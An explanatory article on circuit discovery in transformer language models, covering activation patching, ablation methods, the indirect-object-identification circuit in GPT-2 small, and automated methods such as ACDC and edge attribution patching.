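# Circuit discovery in neural networks by causal intervention

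## What a circuit is and how activation patching works

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers pick one behaviour of a network, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and look for the small part of the network that carries it out. A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph (some of its components and some of the connections between them) that researchers claim carries out the behaviour. The claim is always relative to the method used. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) use the word for any sparse subgraph that recovers much of the full model's performance on a task, and they accept that the result will vary with how the graph is drawn and scored.

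Anyone who has the model's weights can read every activation, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Reading them does not identify the circuit, because activations can contain information that nothing later in the network uses. Suppose a simple classifier can tell from the activations of layer 5 whether the landmark in a sentence is in France. The model's answer may still not depend on that information, and the direct way to find out is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

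A model's activations also hold too much information to interpret just by reading them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model processing "The Colosseum is in". The activations carry the facts that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location, and a component could be active for any of these reasons.

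### The transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token's position that the model's components read from and add to.

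An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the query at the current position with the key at every position so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses these to compute a weighted sum of the values. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values determine what information it takes. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, passing the vector through a set of neurons and adding the result back to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

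The sum is what makes the graph possible. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the input to any component is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components:

input to component j = embedding + output 1 + output 2 + … + output (j − 1)

Each term in that sum is a separate edge. The nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, and the model's input and output, and an edge carries one node's output to another's input. A head in layer 2 therefore has an edge to a head in layer 9, even though the program passes only the total from one layer to the next. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

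The researcher chooses how fine-grained the graph is. Some work uses whole layers as nodes, and some uses single neurons. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) uses heads and MLP layers as nodes but gives each head separate inputs for its query, key and value. This is useful because an edge into the query can change where a head attends, while an edge into the value can only change what it copies. The graph also determines what counts as a direct effect. A head can affect the logits directly through its own term in the final sum, or indirectly by changing the input to a later head, and many heads do both.

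### Three runs of the model

Activation patching is the basic experiment on this graph. It uses a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that matches it except for the information the behaviour needs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a form in which the researcher runs the model three times.

1. The clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations.
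2. The corrupted run: give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the output, which should now favour "Rome".
3. The patched run: give it the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the stored clean value. Everything after that component computes as usual from the altered input.

The researcher then scores all three outputs, for example by the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalised effect of the patch is

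(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The value falls below 0 when a component pushes the output away from the right answer. Repeating the third run for every head and MLP layer shows which ones matter.

Activation patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so its results depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. The prompts above differ only in the landmark, so a component that detects English has nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it has almost no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda show that other pairs would locate different components. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" into the English sentence locates the components that handle language, and patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" locates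 those that select which fact about the Colosseum to retrieve. The results hold only for prompts like the ones used.

### Restoring a head and removing it

The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call patching clean activations into a corrupted run denoising. The two methods often give different estimates of how much a component matters.

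In an invented example, the clean logit difference is 4 and the corrupted one is 0. Restoring head A in the corrupted run raises the logit difference to 3, so the patch recovers (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75% of the behaviour. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers it only to 3.5, a loss of (4 − 3.5) / (4 − 0) = 12.5%. The two patches therefore give different estimates of how much of the behaviour head A is responsible for.

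Both measurements can be right if a second head, B, carries the same information and some later component can do most of its work with either. Suppose nothing else in the model matters:

| Head A | Head B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 |
| clean | corrupted | 3 |
| corrupted | clean | 3.5 |
| clean | clean | 4 |

Denoising head A moves from the first row to the second, and noising it moves from the last row to the third. If the effects of the two heads added up, the last row would be 6.5, and denoising and noising would give the same result. A researcher who corrupted only one head at a time would find a loss of 12.5% for A and 25% for B, and might conclude that both are minor, although corrupting both together destroys the behaviour.

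Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the rest of the run is corrupted, while noising tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two interchangeable heads to an OR gate, where denoising finds every part but noising one part at a time misses the duplicates. In an AND gate, where a later component needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted.

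A set of components can also be sufficient to restore the model's answer without being the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone fails, since "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising finds only a cross-section that all the relevant information passes through, which can be much smaller than the circuit.

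Noising can also understate a head's importance, because backup heads, which normally contribute little, take over part of another head's function when it fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, a head would appear less than a third as important as it is, though noising would usually still detect it.

### What to put in the activation's place

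The method took shape in three papers. Jesse Vig and colleagues (2020) applied causal mediation analysis to language models, replacing the activations of attention heads and neurons to find which ones carried gender bias. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of swap, which they called interchange intervention, to test whether a network's internal states correspond to the variables of a human-written causal model. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* lists inference between sentences with quantifiers and negation among the early applications. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) used a variant they called causal tracing to look for where GPT models store facts. Geiger (2025) has since unified these methods under one theory of causal abstraction. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) included specific circuits and activation patching among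 its suggested topics.

Meng and colleagues corrupted the prompt by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its subject, instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the subject for a similar one, on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, and found that noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as the swap did. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model, and attention patterns in GPT-2 small provide some evidence. In sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads put on average 0.58 of their attention on the name that should come next. When the names were swapped, the pattern was the same with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the attention split between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever the tokens line up, but they don't call the results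 from noise illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak.

Often the aim is only to remove a component and see whether the behaviour survives, which is called ablation. The usual replacements for the component's activation delete different information. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which deletes everything the component contributes, including anything that is the same on every input. Mean ablation inserts the component's average activation over a set of prompts. Resample ablation inserts its activation on a different prompt, so noising is one form of it. Miller and colleagues explain that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the prompts and keep what is constant. For example, if every prompt is an English sentence about a landmark, both methods keep the information that the text is in English and about a landmark.

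Lawrence Chan and colleagues make the best-known case for resampling in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They take the claim that a component doesn't matter to mean that its activations carry no information about the present input that the behaviour needs. Later components may still rely on those activations having their usual size and spread, so filling the component with huge arbitrary numbers would break the model even if the claim were true. Using an activation from a random other input tests the claim and little else, because it keeps the usual distribution but removes the link to the present input. Zero and the mean can both be values the component never produces. For example, if a component outputs +1 for half the prompts and −1 for the rest, its mean is 0, and nothing in training determined how later layers respond to a 0.

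Replacing an activation with a constant can also hide a component's importance. For example, if training randomly switched components off, component 3 might learn to take over whenever component 2 outputs zero. Zeroing component 2 would then activate component 3, so performance would hold and component 2 would look unimportant. With a resampled activation, component 3 would stay inactive and performance would drop, revealing that component 2 matters.

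The argument against zero seems hard to answer. Resampling has a problem too. An activation from another prompt can insert wrong information as well as delete the right information, and then the drop in performance overstates how much the model needed the component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) later proposed inserting the constant that minimizes the ablated model's loss. In tests on factual recall, this method identified the important components better than earlier methods did.

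### Choosing a measure

Logit difference is the usual measure. It is unaffected by components that raise the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" equally, such as one that promotes city names in general. It also suits the residual stream, because each component's contribution to the final sum adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits. The effect on probability is less consistent. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that a component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

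This formula can mistake damage for recovery. Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted prompt, which favours the other answer just as strongly. A patch that disrupts the model and leaves both answers with equal logits gives a difference of 0, which the formula scores as 50% recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem.

A worse fault of probability as a metric is that it can miss components that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested it on two such heads in GPT-2 small. Corruption had already cut the probability of the right name to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and they counted a head as harmful only if the drop reached 0.027. One head produced a drop of 0.022, so the probability metric missed it. Logit difference detected both heads. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing all the names with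 unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both.

KL divergence compares the patched run's whole output distribution with the clean run's. For clean probabilities P and patched probabilities Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P / Q), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It doesn't require choosing a right and a wrong answer. It also penalises change in either direction, so a circuit can't score better than the full model by leaving out the heads that work against the answer. Conmy and colleagues use it to score circuits. Its drawback is that it also counts changes unrelated to the behaviour being studied. If a patch makes "the" more likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the divergence grows even when the relative probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" stay the same. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several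 measures on each patched run, which takes very little compute compared with the run itself. Where the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most.

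## Path patching and the circuit for indirect object identification

One of the best-studied circuits in any language model supplies the missing name in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most likely mistake is "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched GPT-2 small for the attention heads responsible. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the mean logit difference (the indirect object's logit minus the subject's) was 3.56. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time and gave it an average probability of 49%.

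Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit roughly follows three steps that would solve the task: list the names so far, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

The corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer. Mean ablation also uses average activations over these prompts, computed separately for each template. Averaging over the original prompts would have removed too little information, because the averages would still encode that a name was repeated.

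### Path patching

Patching a head's whole output doesn't separate the head's direct effect from its indirect ones. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out which heads act on which. It changes only what one head, the sender, contributes to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits.

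1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Hold every other head at its clean output, but let the MLP layers recompute. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the clean prompt a last time and insert the recorded value at the receiver. Everything after the receiver computes as usual.

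Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through another head. A large drop in the logit difference in step 3 then means the route from sender to receiver carries information needed for the task. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

This form of path patching recomputes the MLP layers, so a "direct" route between two heads can still pass through any MLP layer between them. If MLP layers count as nodes, this route contains several edges rather than one. The method is also a type of noising, so it can miss heads that perform the same function.

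### From the output back to the repeated name

The search started at the logits and found 26 attention heads, which fall into seven classes. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | contribute more when the Name Movers are missing |
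| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | attend from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about "John" to the next word |

Corrupting the paths from the three Name Mover Heads to the final residual stream lowered the logit difference most. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". The more one of them attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended only to a given name, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20%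 for an average head.

The Name Movers copy whatever they attend to, so the next step was to find what directs their attention to the right name. The receivers were the Name Movers' queries at the last word of the prompt, and the four S-Inhibition Heads had the largest effect on them. Corrupting the paths from all four heads to these queries at once moved the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-Inhibition Heads put about half their attention (0.51) on the second "John".

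They could be passing on the name to avoid, or the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. Swapping the two names in the first clause reverses the information about position, and using random names removes the information about which name it was. The resulting logit differences were:

| Information about the name | Position correct | Position reversed |
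|---|---|---|
| correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name fits these values with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Position is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and name is 1, 0 or −1. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position effect seems to depend on the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because patching from prompts with a longer opening and the same distance left the logit difference at 3.57.

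The S-Inhibition Heads barely attend to the first "John", so some earlier head must have written that token's position at the second "John". Path patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values identified the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads. Induction heads usually continue repeated sequences by attending to B after A B … A and predicting it again. They rely on Previous Token Heads, which record at B that A came before it. In this circuit, the Induction Heads' output works as a pointer to the first "John", but Wang and colleagues didn't establish how.

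Tests on sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, gave some evidence that the heads perform these functions outside the task. Of all the model's heads, 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that most clearly behaved like induction heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to a token's earlier occurrence, but 0.10 showed no such pattern.

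Patching the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads from prompts with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Patching them from prompts that changed the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop. This is good evidence that the position information comes from these early heads. The evidence for what each early head does is weaker, because Wang and colleagues skipped some planned checks of the weights for lack of time.

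The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which stay intact in every test. Ablating every MLP layer after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task by themselves.

### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that take over

Corrupting the routes from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the logits raised the logit difference. These heads, called Negative Name Mover Heads, attend to names as the Name Mover Heads do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this protects the model from large losses when its prediction is wrong.

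*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) gives a more general explanation, based on how head 10.7 behaves on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect remained. In the names task, the correct name has already appeared and the Name Movers predict it, so head 10.7 lowers its logit too.

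Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three Name Movers at once to check for missed copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model, found other heads now supplying the answer, and kept the eight with the largest effects. Of these, four behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

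Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same effect. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, while removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They then ranked every head by how much more its ablation mattered once the Name Movers were gone. The eight backups ranked near the top. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking computed on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular.

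Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout can't be the full explanation, because McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the Name Movers are gone, and they also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Compensation also occurs outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text and found compensation across model sizes and families. It occurred mostly in later layers and was never complete.

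"Backup" may also be a misleading name. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied an upstream signal in steps from its normal value to its reverse and measured how much later components contributed at each step. A backup component's contribution should stay flat and then jump. But for seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit, it rose linearly as the signal weakened. They conclude that these heads already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely stops them from doing so. This agrees with the account of copy suppression. The other three heads don't fit, though, and most of the paper's evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models.

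### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit can reproduce the model's answers almost perfectly even if it omits the backup heads, which the model can use for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for testing a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the mean logit difference when every head outside C is mean-ablated. C \ K means C with the set of heads K removed.

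Faithfulness asks that the circuit perform about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46, so it recovered 87% of the model's 3.56.

To show why this isn't enough, Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C1 and C2, that run in parallel and feed an OR gate. Either one produces the behaviour, so C1 alone is perfectly faithful, yet it is only half of the mechanism. Completeness asks that the circuit and the model stay similar when both lose the same parts:

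|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C.

In the example, if the proposed circuit is C1 and K is all of C1, removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still has C2 and succeeds. The large difference in performance, called the incompleteness score, shows that the proposed circuit omits C2.

Minimality guards against padding. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which removing v makes a clear difference:

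|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for some K.

The set K accounts for redundancy. If the circuit consists of C1 and C2, removing one part of C1 changes nothing while C2 still works. Once K = C2 is removed, that part of C1 becomes essential.

The circuit did reasonably well on minimality. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total for some choice of K, but the size of the change varied a lot. Removing head 8.10 after the other S-Inhibition Heads cut the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, while removing the backup head 11.9 cut it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

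Completeness was the hardest test. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could try only a few. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. But when Wang and colleagues built the subset K greedily, adding one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit and the model behave very differently when some sets of heads are removed. These sets mix heads from several classes (one contains 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

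Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads and kept only the clearest of the early heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46. Faithfulness alone did not reveal that the naive circuit was incomplete. This became clear when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the model and the naive circuit, and the model did much better. When a greedy search chose the heads to remove, the full and naive circuits scored about equally badly. The full circuit's extra heads fill the gap that Wang and colleagues knew about, but other gaps remain. Gong and colleagues later tested an incomplete version of the circuit and found that adding the heads from their ranking reduced their measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

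### Prompts of other kinds

If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary something. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. However, Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

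The three-step procedure predicts an error rate higher than 23%, because eliminating both names leaves no answer. Yet the model usually answers correctly. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using prompts that mention "Mary" one or two extra times.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit |
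|---|---|---|
| standard | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" repeated once | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" repeated twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the new prompts, where both names repeat, the original circuit performs better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which leaves only the paths from the second "John" into the Duplicate Token Heads, so these heads receive no information that "Mary" also repeats. Head 8.6 splits its attention between the two names in the full model but attends mainly to "John" in the circuit. The circuit therefore gives the right answer because the ablation removed information that the full model uses.

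They then repeated the path patching on the new prompts. All 26 heads reappeared in their old roles, and the circuit gained only 10 edges for each extra "Mary". With these edges, it recovered about 77% of the model's logit difference. The same components therefore seem to handle these prompts, but the three-step procedure doesn't describe what they compute. The choice between two repeated names depends partly on their order, since head 2.2 mostly attends to whichever came first. The model does much better when "Mary" comes first.

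The circuit also misses some of the model's behavior on prompts in the original format. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that it matches over 99% of the model's right answers but only about 15% of its mistakes. Some of the influence it misses comes from the object. They extended the circuit until it reproduced 137 more mistakes, then replaced the information about the object, such as "bone", with information about "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases, largely by changing what the S-Inhibition Heads passed on.

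All these studies average over many prompts, which could hide separate mechanisms for different kinds of sentence. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier outputs made each head attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups according to whether the indirect object or the subject came first. Head 9.9 copies the answer in both groups but receives different information. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and 9.9 responds to that mark. When the indirect object comes first, 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive at best. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size,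 the circuits fell into groups according to the wording of the template instead.

Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted one circuit for a copying task from prompts with common tokens and another from prompts with rare ones. The circuits had different edges, but each worked about as well on the other kind of prompt. Franco and colleagues have a stronger case for two mechanisms because they compared both the edges and the information reaching each head. Testing the circuit from each group of prompts on the other group would be a more direct check.

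## Automated search: ACDC and attribution patching

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for identifying indirect objects by hand, deciding after each result which paths to patch next. Conmy and colleagues automated this search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that tests the edges of the graph one after another. Researchers still have to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the graph beforehand, and work out afterwards what each component does.

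### Cutting one edge at a time

ACDC needs clean prompts, matched corrupted prompts and a threshold. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards.

1. Start at the output node.
2. Cut one of the edges into the node by replacing what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges cut earlier stay cut.
3. Run the model on the clean prompts and measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the reduced graph.
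4. If the cut raised the divergence by less than the threshold, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
5. After testing every edge into the node, move back to the next node and repeat from step 2.

The edges left at the end form the circuit. If a node loses all its outgoing edges, its incoming edges can no longer affect the output, so the algorithm removes them too.

In an invented example, the threshold is 0.05 and a node has three incoming edges:

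| Edge | Divergence before | Divergence after | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | cut |
| b | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | cut |
| c | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | keep |

The threshold applies to the rise in divergence from each cut, not to the total, so small rises add up. Here the divergence ends at 0.05, although neither cut raised it by more than 0.03. A thousand cuts that each raised it by 0.001 would all pass the test and bring the divergence to 1.

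The order of the tests can also affect which edges ACDC keeps. In this example, ACDC tested edge c only after cutting a and b. Suppose a and c carry the same information. If ACDC had tested c first, a would still have supplied that information, and cutting c might have worsened the metric by only 0.02. ACDC would then have cut c and kept a. Conmy and colleagues checked this on a toy model with an OR gate, and ACDC kept only one of the gate's two inputs. The order also affected their results in one experiment on a small language model.

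### What ACDC recovered

ACDC's best-known result concerns prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this Greater-Than task by hand. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the earlier circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. But the earlier circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC found about a quarter of them.

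On the names task, one run selected nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the right answer's logit. A run with a threshold about 14 times smaller included them, but its circuit grew to 443 edges and contained heads that the original study hadn't found. When the search used logit difference instead of KL divergence, it missed the negative heads at every threshold.

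To test the method more broadly, Conmy and colleagues treated the hand-made circuits as correct and varied the threshold. They scored the results by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. The third task below, completing Python documentation, uses a small four-layer model.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task's own measure, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zero ablation |
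|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

Depending on the measure, ACDC can therefore recover a circuit well or do no better than guessing. The 68-edge circuit came from a run that used the task's own measure (the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones), which did slightly worse than guessing across all thresholds. One good circuit at one threshold is weak evidence that the method will work on a new behaviour, where nobody knows the correct circuit in advance.

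ACDC is also slow, because it runs the model once for each edge it tests, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. The nine-head run took 8 minutes on one data-centre GPU, using a simplified graph that didn't separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours, even though GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

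### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Let M be the measure, such as the logit difference, a the activation of a component on the clean prompt, and a′ its activation on the corrupted one. Activation patching computes the true change, M(a′) − M(a). For a small change in the activation, M is close to a straight line whose slope is the gradient, so

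estimated change = (a′ − a) × gradient of M at a

For a vector of activations, the multiplication is a dot product.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components the model has. The forward passes, one on each prompt, supply a and a′ for every component. The backward pass, the same computation that training uses, supplies all the gradients. The saving is large for fine-grained graphs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, reads a 1,024-token prompt, with each token position treated separately. Activation patching would need a separate run for each of the 2.7 billion.

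The estimate is wrong wherever M is curved. For example, if M(a) = a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 2, the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimated change is 2 × 1 = 2, while the true change is 4 − 1 = 3. The missing 1 is the next term in the Taylor series, half the second derivative times the square of the step: ½ × 2 × 1² = 1.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to edges. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each edge by multiplying the change in the earlier node's output by the gradient at the later node's input. Because that input is a sum, EAP can use the same gradient for every edge into it. EAP ranks all edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many of the top ones as the researcher wants.

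EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks (names, Greater-Than and Python), and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. This is strange because EAP approximates the kind of patching that ACDC does exactly, and the approximation is poor. On the Python task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large as they should have been. Despite such errors, a ranking can still be useful if the important edges come out near the top. Syed and colleagues also ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept, and the combination did better than EAP alone.

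### Repairing the estimate

EAP fails completely when the gradient at the clean activation is zero. It can't use KL divergence as its metric, for example, because the unpatched model is at the minimum of that measure, where the gradient is zero. The gradient can also be zero when a component inside the network operates on a flat part of a function, even if the function changes further along.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) dealt with this by averaging gradients along the way from one prompt to the other. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows the technique of integrated gradients:

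1. Run the model on both prompts and record the change in every node's output.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions. Five blends were enough in their tests.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradients.
4. Average the gradients for each edge and multiply by the change in the earlier node's output.
5. Choose the edges with the largest absolute scores.

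For M(a) = a², five evenly spaced points between the two values, including the clean end, have gradients of 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.4 and 2. These average to an estimate of 2.8, much closer to the true 3. In principle, blending also helps with duplicates. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. If a blend weakens both inputs together, the gate eventually starts to respond, and both inputs receive some credit.

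Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by measuring how faithful the circuits were. EAP-IG equalled or beat EAP on all of them. The gap was widest on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed entirely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and the task needs that edge. On the names task, however, circuits from exact activation patching soon recovered over 80% of the model's logit difference, while EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 60%.

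Kramár and colleagues looked for components with large true effects that attribution patching ranks low. They found two causes of these errors, and their method, AtP*, addresses both.

Saturated attention is one cause. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to its query or key barely move the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Patching in a very different query could still move the attention elsewhere. AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

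The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the measure by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect part is −10, the estimated total effect is zero. AtP* repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute results. The direct and indirect parts are unlikely to cancel in every one of these estimates.

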